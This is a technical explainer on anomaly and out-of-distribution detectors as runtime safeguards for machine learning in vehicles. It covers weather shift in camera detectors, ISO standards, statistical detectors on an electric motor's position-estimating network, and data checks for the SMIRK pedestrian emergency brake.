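# Anomaly detection as a runtime safeguard for machine learning in vehicles

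## What an anomaly detector does in a vehicle

Anomaly detection means finding data that do not fit a pattern of normal data. In a vehicle, an anomaly detector, or monitor, works alongside a machine-learning component such as the neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. The detector gives each sample an anomaly score, which measures how far the sample departs from normal data, and flags any sample whose score exceeds a threshold. During development, engineers use the flags to check the data they use to build and test the component. On the road, a flag can trigger a fallback, either a simpler function or a safe manoeuvre such as slowing down.

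Vehicles need such a check because a trained network learns its rules from examples, and its developers cannot tell from inspecting the network in which conditions it will fail.

### A camera network in the rain

Suppose developers train a camera network only on images from clear days, and the car then drives into heavy rain. Drops blur the outlines of other vehicles, and the wet road reflects their lights. The network processes the image like any other and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "person" and a confidence between 0 and 1. No step in that calculation compares the image with the training images, so the network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. For this reason, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the network's output scores cannot be used without modification to detect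 failures. An overlooked object is even harder to notice. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that a miss leaves no trace at run time, because the list has no box for the object and therefore no low confidence score to check.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them, without further training, on images of fog, rain, snow and night. Mean average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, fell by up to 62.9% at night. DETR, the weakest of the five, kept about 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions. The bad-weather images came from a different data set, with other cameras and streets, so the conditions may not account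 for the whole drop. The detectors also differed in how well their confidence matched their correctness, and the widely used YOLO detectors did best.

Rain is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. The correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian" in the rain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other causes, including a camera that starts to blur, training data that over-represent some situations, and a car built for American roads that someone imports to Britain. A different problem occurs when the input belongs to none of the network's classes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no class for dogs. A cleaner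 image or a backup sensor may help against covariate shift, but that network cannot classify the dog correctly, however sharp the image. Both kinds of input are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the component's training data; the opposite is in-distribution.

### Four places to look

Engineers can search for anomalies in the training data, the test data, the live inputs and the outputs. Excluding a sample means different things depending on where it was found.

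Excluding a training sample means deleting it or correcting its label before the network learns from it. Typical candidates are corrupted images, wrong labels and scenes outside the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, that the developers have specified for the system's use. A rare but legitimate scene can also get a high anomaly score. Deleting it would weaken the network where it already has few examples, so it is better to collect more images of the same kind.

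Developers use test data to estimate how well the component will perform in use. Images from outside the ODD distort this estimate, so developers exclude them. Someone has to check each image first, because a rule that drops every odd-looking image also drops the hard cases and makes the estimate too optimistic. A detector can also show that the test set as a whole differs from the training set, which may be due to a mistake in how the developers divided their data.

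Excluding a live input means that the vehicle ignores whatever the component computes from it and temporarily relies on something else.

A monitor can also check the network's output. It can reject an estimated motor position that changes more between two readings than the motor could have turned, or a pedestrian detection that appears in one frame and is gone in the next. The vehicle then keeps the previous value, uses a second source or switches to the fallback. Some monitors instead check the network's internal activations.

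### The common recipe

Most detectors, simple or elaborate, come about in the same five steps.

1. Engineers collect data from normal operation, often the training data of the monitored component itself. Any anomaly that slips into this collection will later count as normal.
2. They fit a description of those data. It can be as plain as a mean and a spread for each sensor value. It can also be an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild them, and that rebuilds unfamiliar data badly because its training covered only normal data. The region of values that the description treats as normal is the nominal envelope.
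3. For each new sample the detector computes a score, for instance a distance from the centre of the normal data or the autoencoder's reconstruction error.
4. Engineers set the threshold on held-out data, normal samples that they kept out of the fitting. If they will accept flags on 1% of normal samples, they choose the value that 99% of the held-out scores stay below.
5. They decide what a flag triggers.

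Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) follow this sequence in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* for a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor. For the fifth step, they place monitors at three levels. At the model level, checks catch a failure close to its source. At the level of the surrounding system, backup controllers or rule-based logic can take over from the model. At the vehicle level, a manager switches the vehicle to a safe mode when conditions fall outside the ODD.

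The fourth step requires about 3,000 independent normal samples, with none flagged, to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. This is because a detector with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass that test with a probability of 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so these amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent samples.

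A threshold is also reliable only in conditions like those of the held-out data. Taylor and colleagues show this for a related threshold, the confidence above which an object detector reports an object. They calibrated it on clear days so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. Separate night-time thresholds brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

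Engineers must also choose where the detector sits. Hodge and colleagues distinguish a "filter", which is part of the monitored network, from a "wrapper", a second algorithm around it. A filter needs little extra computing, but its quality depends on the network's. A wrapper produces an independent result but competes with the network for processor time. Either way, the score must be ready by the deadline, after which the vehicle can no longer use it.

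### One traffic-sign reader, three kinds of trouble

Writers often confuse the similar-sounding terms ODD and OOD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that reads traffic signs in a car for the European market.

If the car meets a Chinese traffic sign, it is outside its ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it. A third sign appears in plenty of training images, but the network still misreads it because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings happened to leave it unlearned.

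These cases call for different monitors, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies monitors along the same lines. An ODD monitor checks the stated conditions, and a satellite position is enough to establish that the car is in China. An OOD monitor compares the image with the training data and may flag both the Chinese sign and the rare European one. It will not flag the misread sign, which looks like hundreds of training images. To catch that error, a monitor has to examine the network's internal states or outputs, which the paper calls out-of-model-scope monitoring.

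A car can also leave its ODD while its camera images stay in-distribution. If the ODD allows only motorways and the car turns off into a town, the speed-limit signs there may look exactly like those in the training images. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" broadly enough to include the misread sign. The narrower sense, "unlike the training data", excludes it. An unusual input can also still produce a correct output.

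The weather experiment by Mahin and colleagues may include a case of poor coverage. Their training images showed 139,549 cars but only 2,732 buses, and when conditions changed, performance fell most on buses and comparatively little on cars. The fog images contained only 23 buses, though, so this is at most a hint.

### How many flags are right

A false alarm is a flag on data that the monitored component would have handled correctly. For a first calculation, it is enough to divide frames into normal and anomalous and count every flag on a normal frame as a false alarm.

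A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 108 false flags an hour, or one every 33 seconds on average. If each false flag sends the car into its fallback for five seconds, and these periods don't overlap, the function is off for nine minutes in every hour. Its availability, the share of operating time it is in use, drops to 85%.

Because real anomalies are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is anomalous, and that the detector flags 95% of anomalous frames (its detection rate) and 1% of normal frames (its false-alarm rate). In a million frames, it would flag 95 of the 100 anomalous frames and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, would be correct.

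| False-alarm rate | False flags per hour | Correct flags per hour | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,080 | 10 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 10 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 10 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. A detector that caught every anomaly but kept a 1% false-alarm rate would still be right in only 0.99% of its flags. The base rate, the share of frames that are anomalous, matters far more. In a storm that makes half of all frames anomalous, the original detector is right in 99% of its flags. A figure for how often a detector's flags are right therefore means little without the base rate in the data used to measure it.

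Whether a vehicle should respond to a flag with a 0.94% chance of being right depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. Taylor and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which detected objects to keep, and it also applies to flags. If avoiding one miss is worth λ false alarms, the vehicle should act whenever the probability that the alarm is real is at least 1/(1+λ). At 0.94%, that means avoiding one miss must be worth at least about 105 false alarms. Storing the frame for later study easily meets this condition, since a false alarm then does almost no harm. Hard braking on a motorway with traffic close behind meets it less easily, since a false alarm could cause a collision.

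The hourly figures are averages, and flags tend to come in clusters. Low sun that triggers false flags for two seconds can produce 60 of them, so 108 false flags in an hour may come from two incidents.

### The three ISO documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the safety of these systems in road vehicles among three documents. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction because of broken hardware or errors in the design or software. It does not cover nominal performance, according to the scope of the draft for Part 8 (ISO, 2026). A camera network that runs as its developers built it but misses a pedestrian in the rain has not malfunctioned in this sense.

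ISO 21448 covers that case under "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These include poor performance and gaps in the specification. Heavy rain would be a triggering condition, the standard's term for a circumstance that exposes such an insufficiency.

ISO/PAS 8800, a Publicly Available Specification from December 2024, covers AI elements, including the insufficient outputs of a trained model. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and models in a function that estimates a battery's charge with a neural network, and ISO 26262 to the rest of the function. These two documents suffice because the function uses no complex sensors.

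Their demands on runtime monitoring follow the same division. ISO 26262 calls for safety mechanisms against faults, with stricter demands where the risk is higher. ISO 21448 includes activities during operation to keep the intended function safe. ISO/PAS 8800 requires continuous monitoring of the AI system after deployment and mechanisms to respond to unacceptable risks, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a new approval for any modified AI system before it returns to operation, so a manufacturer that retrains a network in response to flags has to approve it again. The scope statements of the three documents do not prescribe a particular detector or a permissible false-alarm rate. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a numerical false-alarm rate that the detector must achieve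 at a given detection rate.

ISO is revising ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, though the published editions remain current. It opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of ISO 26262 Part 8, on supporting processes, on October 14, 2026, and put Part 10, the guidelines, to the vote the same day (ISO, 2026). Both parts belong to the successor to the 2018 edition. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that successor for some time in 2027. ISO registered a project for the successor to ISO 21448 in October 2025 (ISO, 2025). It has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 10, 2026 (ISO, 2024), and a full International Standard in several parts is to follow it. On October 7, 2026, ISO registered the projects for Part 1 of that standard, on definitions and concepts (ISO, 2026), and Part 2, on general requirements (ISO, 2026).

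## Simple statistical detectors on an electric motor controller

Scholz and colleagues' motor-control network takes only four numbers as input at a time, so a detector for it can be simple enough to check by hand. Before evaluating any detector, the team also measured how much disturbance the network could tolerate. This makes it possible to distinguish useful flags from false alarms, which is harder in experiments that only count flags.

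Two of the four authors work for Infineon, which sells the AURIX microcontrollers that the study recommends for such networks. The other two work at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that had assessed the same chip family for AI safety, according to Power Systems Design's *Microcontrollers for Embedded AI Application Development Receive Safety Assessment from Fraunhofer IKS*. These ties are a reason for caution about the hardware advice. The detector results are less suspect because most of them are disappointing.

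### A network in place of a sensor

Many electric cars use a permanent magnet synchronous motor, in which coils produce a rotating magnetic field that turns the rotor by pulling on its magnets. The controller must know the rotor's angle at every moment to point the field in the right direction. Vehicles usually get this angle from a position sensor on the rotor, used alongside current sensors in the motor's three phases, as Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ TC3xx microcontroller* describes. Scholz and colleagues leave out the position sensor to save money and space. At higher speeds, a neural network estimates the angle from the currents and voltages.

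A standard calculation, the Clarke transformation, reduces the three phase currents to two numbers, iα and iβ, which are the coordinates of an arrow that rotates with the magnetic field. Two more numbers, vα and vβ, describe the voltage in the same way. The network uses these four inputs to compute the sine and cosine of the rotor angle, because the angle itself jumps from 360° back to 0°. The team tested the network on a 6,000 rpm motor and notes that it would need retraining and new validation for a full-sized vehicle drive.

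Such a network can be small. *Neural Network Based Position Estimation for Field-Oriented Control of PMSM*, a tutorial for the same chip family from MathWorks, the maker of the engineering software MATLAB, uses a network with two fully connected layers and an activation layer. The training data come from a simulated motor at 1,100 combinations of speed and torque, each recorded only after the currents and voltages have settled. A detector fitted to such recordings would have no examples of an accelerating motor, so it might flag ordinary acceleration as an anomaly.

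In *Verification and Deployment of AI-Based Virtual Sensors on Infineon AURIX TC4x*, Gecic and Garcia (2025) instead collected data from a real motor, using a brake to produce a wide range of operating conditions. Their demonstration also includes a detector that separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution data.

### Setting the tolerance first

Scholz and colleagues call the network robust to a disturbance if, at every strength within a specified range, at least 95% of its estimates stay within 3° of the correct value. In symbols, for every strength m in the range,

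Pr(error ≤ 3° | m) ≥ 0.95.

The team derived the 3° limit from the behaviour of the whole motor. In simulations, they added constant errors and random noise to the position signal and checked the motor's speed against two limits, a deviation of 2% and a duration of 10 milliseconds, which is one turn of the shaft at 6,000 rpm. For loads between 0.0025 and 0.004 newton metres, the motor still met the team's 99.5% acceptability target with constant position errors of −10° to −5°. The team chose the stricter limit of ±3° to leave a margin.

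The rule allows the remaining 5% of estimates to be wrong by any amount. The wrong estimates may also come in a row, which would disturb the motor more than the same number scattered over many turns.

Part of the margin must also cover the error introduced by moving the network from the development computer to the chip, which stores the network's numbers less precisely. The team allowed 1° for this. More than 95% of the resulting differences in the sine and cosine outputs were below 0.005, which corresponds to roughly 0.3°.

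The next step was to decide which faults to simulate and how large to make them.

| Disturbance | What it does to the inputs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Multiplies them by a factor | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Bias | Adds a constant | −0.667 to 0.667 |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random values with a given standard deviation | 0 to 0.0133 |
| Series shift | Shifts currents or voltages in time | 0 to 8 steps |
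| Short fault | Adds a brief offset | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Omission | Sets them to zero | 1 to 4 steps |
| Constant fault | Freezes them at one value | 1 to 8 steps |

The ranges for gain, bias and noise come from typical specifications of current sensors, with one of Infineon's own sensors as an example. The team assumed the other four ranges. The ranges are not equally demanding, because the largest bias is 50 times the standard deviation of the strongest noise.

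The network met the 95% rule for gain, noise, short faults, omissions and constant faults. Bias could push it outside the tolerance even within the specified range. A series shift could too, although the team considers the shifts it tested longer than those in real systems. For bias, the team recommends first improving the network, for example by adding offsets to the training data, and using a monitor only for what the network still can't handle.

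The network was almost certain to pass the test for omissions and constant faults, because the team altered only about 1% of the samples. A network that was within 3° on 96% of clean samples would have passed even if it had got every altered sample wrong. The test therefore gives little information about what happens *during* such a fault.

### Four ways to score a sample

All four detectors learn from the network's training data and give each new sample x = (iα, iβ, vα, vβ) a score.

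**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a sample lies from the average of the normal data, taking into account how the signals vary together:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the training data and C is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each signal and the covariance of each pair of signals. The superscript T turns the column of differences into a row, so the product is a single number.

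Two signals are enough to see the effect. Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. For two such signals a and b, the formula becomes

d² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19.

At the point (1.5, −1.5), this gives 8.55/0.19 = 45, so the distance is 6.7. At (1.5, 1.5), it gives 0.45/0.19 = 2.37, so the distance is 1.5. A separate limit of 2 on each signal would pass both points, since no value exceeds 1.5. The Mahalanobis distance is larger at the first point because the signals have moved in opposite directions. Their difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a difference of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations.

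The formula works for any number of signals. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applies it to 1,056 numbers computed from the camera images and pose of a robot that scoops rice. Engineers can also apply it to a network's internal activations.

**Diagonal distance** is a cheaper variant. In its usual form, it ignores the correlations and uses only each signal's own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ:

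d(x) = √[((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((x₄ − μ₄)/σ₄)²]

Both points in the example now score 2.1, so the detector cannot distinguish them. Scholz and colleagues describe their version briefly and also mention a motor-specific correlation between voltage and current, so their formula may differ from this one.

**Kernel density estimation (KDE)** makes no assumption about the overall shape of the normal data. It places a small hump, the kernel K, on each of the n training samples and adds the humps up:

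p(x) = [K((x − x₁)/w) + … + K((x − xₙ)/w)] / (n·w⁴)

The width w determines how far each training sample's influence extends, and the exponent 4 is the number of signals. A sample far from all training samples gets a low density p(x), and −log p(x) can serve as its anomaly score. If w is too small, the detector flags normal samples that fall between the training samples, but if w is too large, the humps around the training samples merge and hide real gaps in the data.

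**Histogram-based outlier score (HBOS)** looks at one signal at a time. Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, build a histogram for each signal, scale it so that its tallest bar has height 1, and look up the height hᵢ of the bar into which the new value falls. They then add up the logarithms of the inverse heights:

HBOS(x) = log(1/h₁) + … + log(1/h₄)

A value in the tallest bar adds nothing, while a value in a bar one-tenth as high adds log 10, or 2.3 with natural logarithms. The bars can all have the same width or all hold the same number of samples. Goldstein and Dengel recommend the second option when the data contain large gaps. As a rule of thumb, the number of bars is the square root of the number of samples.

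Adding the scores treats the signals as independent. *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (2025) also describes this as a limitation of the method. In the example with two correlated signals, 1.5 and −1.5 are equally common for each signal, so HBOS gives both points the same score.

Goldstein and Dengel tested HBOS on three data sets, using a measure on which 1 means that every anomaly scores above every normal sample and 0.5 is chance. HBOS scored 0.99 and 0.92 on two of them. On the third, where anomalies were unusual only compared with nearby samples, it scored 0.77, while a nearest-neighbour method scored 0.99.

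### What the detectors flagged

Scholz and colleagues added the disturbances to the test data and increased them beyond the ranges in the table above. Each cell below gives the approximate share of samples flagged, first on clean data and then at the largest disturbance.

| Disturbance | Could the network tolerate it? | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | KDE | HBOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Not over the whole range | 3% → 20% | 0% → 5% | 3% → 50% | 3% → 65% |
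| Gain | Yes | 3% → 60% | 2% → 18% | 3% → 78% | 1% → 83% |
| Gaussian noise | Within the range, not far beyond it | 0% → 90% | 0% → 42% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 100% |
| Series shift | Not over the whole range | 3% → 78% | 0% → 5% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 65% |
| Omission, constant and short faults | Yes | 3% → 3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 1% |

Bias is the most important fault to detect in this motor, but all four detectors did poorly on it. At the largest bias, even HBOS, the best of them, left about a third of the samples unflagged, and the diagonal distance left 95% unflagged.

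The detectors' ranking reverses under gain. The network can tolerate this disturbance, so most of the flags are false alarms, and HBOS raised the most. The diagonal distance raised the fewest, but its 18% still exceeded the limit of about 10% that the team accepts at the largest harmless disturbance. Its lead is weak evidence that it is a better detector, because it also flagged the least under bias, noise and series shift, and a detector that never raised a flag would rank first under gain.

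The last row is weak evidence of how well the detectors work, because only about 1% of the samples were altered. Even a perfect detector could have raised the flagged share by only about one percentage point. The paper gives this as the reason the faults were hard to detect, and it accepts the result because the network tolerated them.

The team also varied the motor's load, which is an operating condition and not a sensor fault. The detectors were not supposed to flag loads up to 0.005, presumably in newton metres. In that region, the diagonal distance reportedly flagged up to 35% of the data, Mahalanobis up to 45%, KDE up to 75% and HBOS up to 90%. Above 0.01, where the detectors were supposed to flag the load, three of them flagged practically everything, but the diagonal distance did so only above 0.03. A monitor that flags ordinary changes in load would greatly reduce the function's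 availability in a vehicle.

The text and the table of the study disagree in three places:

- The text lists gain once among the disturbances that the network tolerates and once among those that degrade it. The table asks for few flags, and the robustness test supports that, at least for changes of up to 5%. If gain were harmful, HBOS would be the best detector for it instead of the worst.
- For Gaussian noise, the text first names the diagonal distance as the best method and then HBOS. The numbers favour HBOS, with 100% flagged against 42%.
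- The text says that no detector fully met the target for Gaussian noise. HBOS went from about 0% to about 100%, which is what the table asks for. It may have begun to flag noise that the network could still tolerate, but the two end points cannot settle that.

The percentages are also better than a detector could be expected to achieve in a vehicle, because Scholz and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each combination of detector and disturbance. This would explain why the Mahalanobis detector flagged 3% of clean samples in one row and none in another. On the road, the detector has to use a threshold chosen before anyone knows which fault will occur.

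Even a 3% false alarm rate is high for a motor controller. At 10,000 estimates a second, a plausible rate for this kind of control, a healthy motor would trigger 300 flags a second. The controller could not react to single flags and would have to track the share of flagged samples over many turns of the motor. It might then still detect a lasting bias that raises this share from 3% to 20%, although most individual samples would pass.

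Finally, the table does not show whether the detectors flagged the samples that the network got wrong. HBOS flagged 65% of samples at the largest bias, but those may not be the ones on which the network made errors.

### Signals that run in a circle

The geometry of the signals may explain part of these results, though this explanation is reasoned from the formulas and is not a finding of the study.

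At constant speed and load, the current vector keeps its length and rotates, so healthy samples of iα and iβ lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of that circle. The Mahalanobis and diagonal distances both measure from the average, so they score the centre as the most normal point, although no healthy sample falls there.

If healthy samples of the two current signals lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, each signal has mean 0 and variance ½, and the two are uncorrelated. Every healthy sample then has a Mahalanobis distance of √2, or about 1.41. An omission fault that sets both values to zero moves the sample to the centre, where the distance is 0, so these detectors rate the faulty current as more normal than the healthy current.

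A bias moves the whole circle sideways. With an offset of 0.3, the samples on one side move out to 1.3 from the old centre and those on the other side move in to 0.7. Only about half of the samples score higher than before, and the rest look more normal. This would help explain why the Mahalanobis detector flagged so few samples under bias.

A threshold taken from a statistical table could be too high. If the two signals followed a bell curve, a threshold distance of 3.03 would exclude 1% of normal samples. But they trace a circle, so the current could more than double before the distance reached 3.03. Held-out data from this one operating point would give a threshold close to 1.41.

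HBOS fails at the corner (1, 1) instead. With 20 bars of equal width, healthy samples score between about 1.4 and 2.3, and the centre correctly scores higher, at 3.0. But the corner scores 0, the lowest possible value, although its current is 41% too large. A point moving around a circle spends more time near the extreme values of each coordinate than near zero, so the outermost bars of both histograms are the tallest. Each of the corner's coordinates is therefore common on its own, and HBOS does not check whether the two can occur together.

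KDE can represent a ring with a hole because it keeps the individual samples. But a real motor runs at many loads, and each produces a circle of a different size. Together these circles fill much of the disc, so a current that is far too small for the present load may still fall among normal samples.

The voltage arrow also rotates, at a nearly fixed angle to the current arrow for a given speed and load. A time shift between the two changes that angle but doesn't move either circle. The usual diagonal distance therefore stays the same, which fits the 5% in the table. The Mahalanobis distance includes the covariance between current and voltage, so it can respond to the new angle, and it flagged 78%.

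A better envelope would use quantities that do not rotate. The lengths of the current and voltage arrows and the angle between them stay constant while the motor runs steadily, and the controller can calculate all three without knowing the rotor position. If the controller also compares them with the values expected at the present speed and load, the average becomes a sensible centre for the envelope. This would still need testing on the motor, especially during acceleration.

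### What the detectors cost

Scholz and colleagues describe the two distance methods as needing little memory and computing time, and the other two as demanding, especially during training. Their description of HBOS is hard to reconcile with Goldstein and Dengel, who developed it for speed. HBOS took 38 seconds on a million records with 15 features each, compared with almost 24 hours for a widely used neighbour-based method.

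A rough count for the motor's four signals makes the difference clearer. It assumes 10,000 training samples and 100 bars per histogram.

| Detector | Numbers to store | Main work for each new sample |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 8 | About 8 multiplications |
| Mahalanobis | 14 | About 20 multiplications |
| HBOS | About 400 | 4 table look-ups and 3 additions |
| KDE | 40,000 | 10,000 kernel calculations |

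HBOS runs about as fast as the distances but needs more memory, though its histogram bars take up only 1.6 kilobytes at four bytes a number. Building the histograms takes longer, but engineers can do that before the vehicle leaves the factory. KDE needs the most computation. At 10,000 estimates a second, it would have to evaluate 100 million kernels a second, unless engineers thin out the stored samples or replace them with an approximation.

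The Mahalanobis distance takes little computing here only because there are four signals. Its matrix grows with the square of the number of signals, so the rice-scooping robot's 1,056 numbers require more than half a million distinct entries. Detectors that work on whole camera images need far more computing still.

### What a plain plausibility check would catch

Scholz and colleagues conclude that OOD detection alone may not be enough and suggest "system-level sanity checks" for gain, bias and series shift. They do not specify these checks, but several could be based on the physics of the motor.

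An omission is easy to catch when it affects both current values. Each passes through zero twice in every rotation, but both are zero at once only if no current flows, which is implausible while the motor is driving a load. A frozen input is also easy to catch. At 6,000 rpm and 10,000 readings a second, the rotor turns 3.6° between readings, so the current arrow should never stay in the same position for several readings in a row.

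A lasting bias in a current sensor shifts the average of its readings, which should be zero over a full rotation at steady speed. In a motor with three separate current sensors, the three readings should also add up to zero at every moment, so an offset in one of them is visible at once. Engineers can remove some of the bias beforehand, as in the MathWorks example, which calculates the current sensors' offset automatically. This correction does not cover an offset that develops later, as a sensor warms up.

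A gain error in one phase distorts the circle into an ellipse, which a check on the arrow's length can detect. The same gain error in all phases changes only the circle's size, so detecting it requires knowing what current to expect at that load. For a series shift, the controller can compare the time stamps of the current and voltage readings or check the angle between the two arrows. Noise, which HBOS detected well, is the least suited to a fixed rule because any limit on the jitter has to come from data.

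Besides applying the limit on jumps in the estimated position, a detector can check that the squares of the network's sine and cosine outputs add up to 1. Both checks take almost no computation, but neither detects an estimate that is always 10° off.

To find such a steady error, the controller needs a second estimate of the angle. *Temporal Regression-Based Model-Free Sensorless Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor* (2026) describes a method that estimates the angle from how currents and voltages change over time, without a neural network or the motor's electrical parameters. A large difference between the two estimates would be a reason to switch to a fallback. But both methods rely on the same current sensors, so a biased sensor could distort both estimates at once, and the check on the sensor's average would still be necessary.

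## Checking the training and test data of a pedestrian emergency brake

The detectors on the motor controller scored four numbers at a time. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, uses colour camera images that each contain more than a million numbers and need a label giving the pedestrian's position. Errors can occur in the images, in the labels and in how developers divide both into training and test sets.

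SMIRK is open-source software that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it with its data and a safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK's stated use is limited to its ODD, a rural single-lane road in clear daytime weather, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

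A radar tracks objects in front of the car. If the car would hit one of them in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 object detector, which looks for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder, used as the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data. A rule engine then applies simple sanity checks, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. SMIRK combines the results and brakes at full force if its confidence is high enough. The extra checks are meant to prevent braking for a traffic cone or a similar object. The team considers such braking dangerous because the driver cannot counteract it.

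The team generated all the images by script. Eight human figures, including one child, each move through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, represent objects that should not trigger the brake and appear in 20 scenarios each. The simulator recorded ten images a second, which produced about 185 gigabytes of data.

### What the automated checks can find

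Borg and colleagues wrote down what the data had to contain, then used automated tests to check it against these requirements. The left column below lists their checks. The errors in the other two columns are illustrations.

| Check | An error it would expose | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image size matches the camera's | Images from another camera | A night image of the right size |
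| Boxes lie inside the image | Coordinates in the wrong units | A box around a bush |
| Pedestrians appear at 10 to 100 m and in many parts of the image | A script that places nobody beyond 60 m | No distant pedestrians on the left side |
| Boxes vary in their proportions | Figures frozen in one pose | A box that is slightly too large |
| Colours match a reference histogram | Night images | A pedestrian without a label |

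The coverage checks have the same weakness as HBOS on the motor signals. Distance and position can each look complete while some combinations of the two are missing.

The colour histogram helps check properties that are hard to express as a rule. It records the share of pixels in each range of colour or brightness. The team compares new images with the histogram of its existing ones. Suppose the reference shares for four brightness ranges, from dark to bright, are 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. A night image might have 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%. Half the sum of the absolute differences can serve as an anomaly score between 0 and 1, and for this image it is 0.70. A daytime image with 12%, 33%, 37% and 18% scores 0.05, so almost any threshold separates the two.

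However, a histogram does not record where the pixels are, so an upside-down image gets the same score as the original. The check also benefits from SMIRK's narrow ODD, in which the sun is always overhead. Data from real roads include low sun, shade and tunnels, and a nominal envelope wide enough for all of these may also accept some night images.

### Keeping similar images apart

Borg and colleagues divided the data by figure. The development data contain two men, one woman and the cylinder. The internal test data contain another man and woman, the sphere and the cone. The verification data, which engineers from a separate company used for the final tests, contain a businesswoman, a construction worker, the child, the cube and the pyramid. A network that had only memorised the three development figures would therefore do badly in both tests.

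The team used about 80% of the development data for training and the rest for validation, keeping all frames of each video sequence in the same part. A pedestrian walking at 1 metre a second moves only 10 centimetres between consecutive frames. If the team had assigned frames at random, about 96% (1 − 0.2²) of the validation frames would have had at least one direct neighbour in the training data.

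This problem is called data leakage. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. The engineers broadly agreed that data leakage means having the same or very similar data in training and evaluation. They usually noticed leakage through suspicious results, without a dedicated tool, and relied mostly on experience to prevent it.

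Splitting real recordings by sequence is not enough, because a car may drive down the same street on two different days. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this problem in the public driving data sets nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Networks that draw road maps performed significantly worse when researchers put separate areas into the training and test sets.

An anomaly detector cannot find leakage, since a near-copy of a training image looks especially normal to it. Developers need to search for test images that are too similar to training images. One method is perceptual hashing, which gives each image a short code that stays nearly the same after small changes to the image.

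A drawback of splitting the data by figure is that the training data contain no children, although SMIRK's data as a whole do. In the verification data, the object detector found 93.9% of the children and 99.9% of the adults. Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the distance at which SMIRK has to recognise pedestrians. Borg and colleagues relate the result to the child's size, but the lack of children in the training data could also have contributed, and this split cannot separate the two effects. Coverage checks are therefore more informative when developers run them on each part of the data as well as on the whole.

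### When anomalies stay in the training data

Suppose that 2% of the samples used to set a threshold are anomalies, and that they all score higher than the normal data. Of 10,000 samples, 200 are then anomalies. Only the 100 highest-scoring samples are above a threshold at the 99th percentile, so the detector accepts the other 100 anomalies as normal. It would also miss about half of all new anomalies of this kind. The engineers would see nothing wrong, because the detector flags 1% of the samples, as they intended.

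More generally, let ε be the share of such anomalies and α the share of samples that the engineers are willing to flag. If ε is larger than α, the threshold accepts a fraction 1 − α/ε of the anomalies. If ε is smaller, the detector catches them all but flags fewer normal samples than planned.

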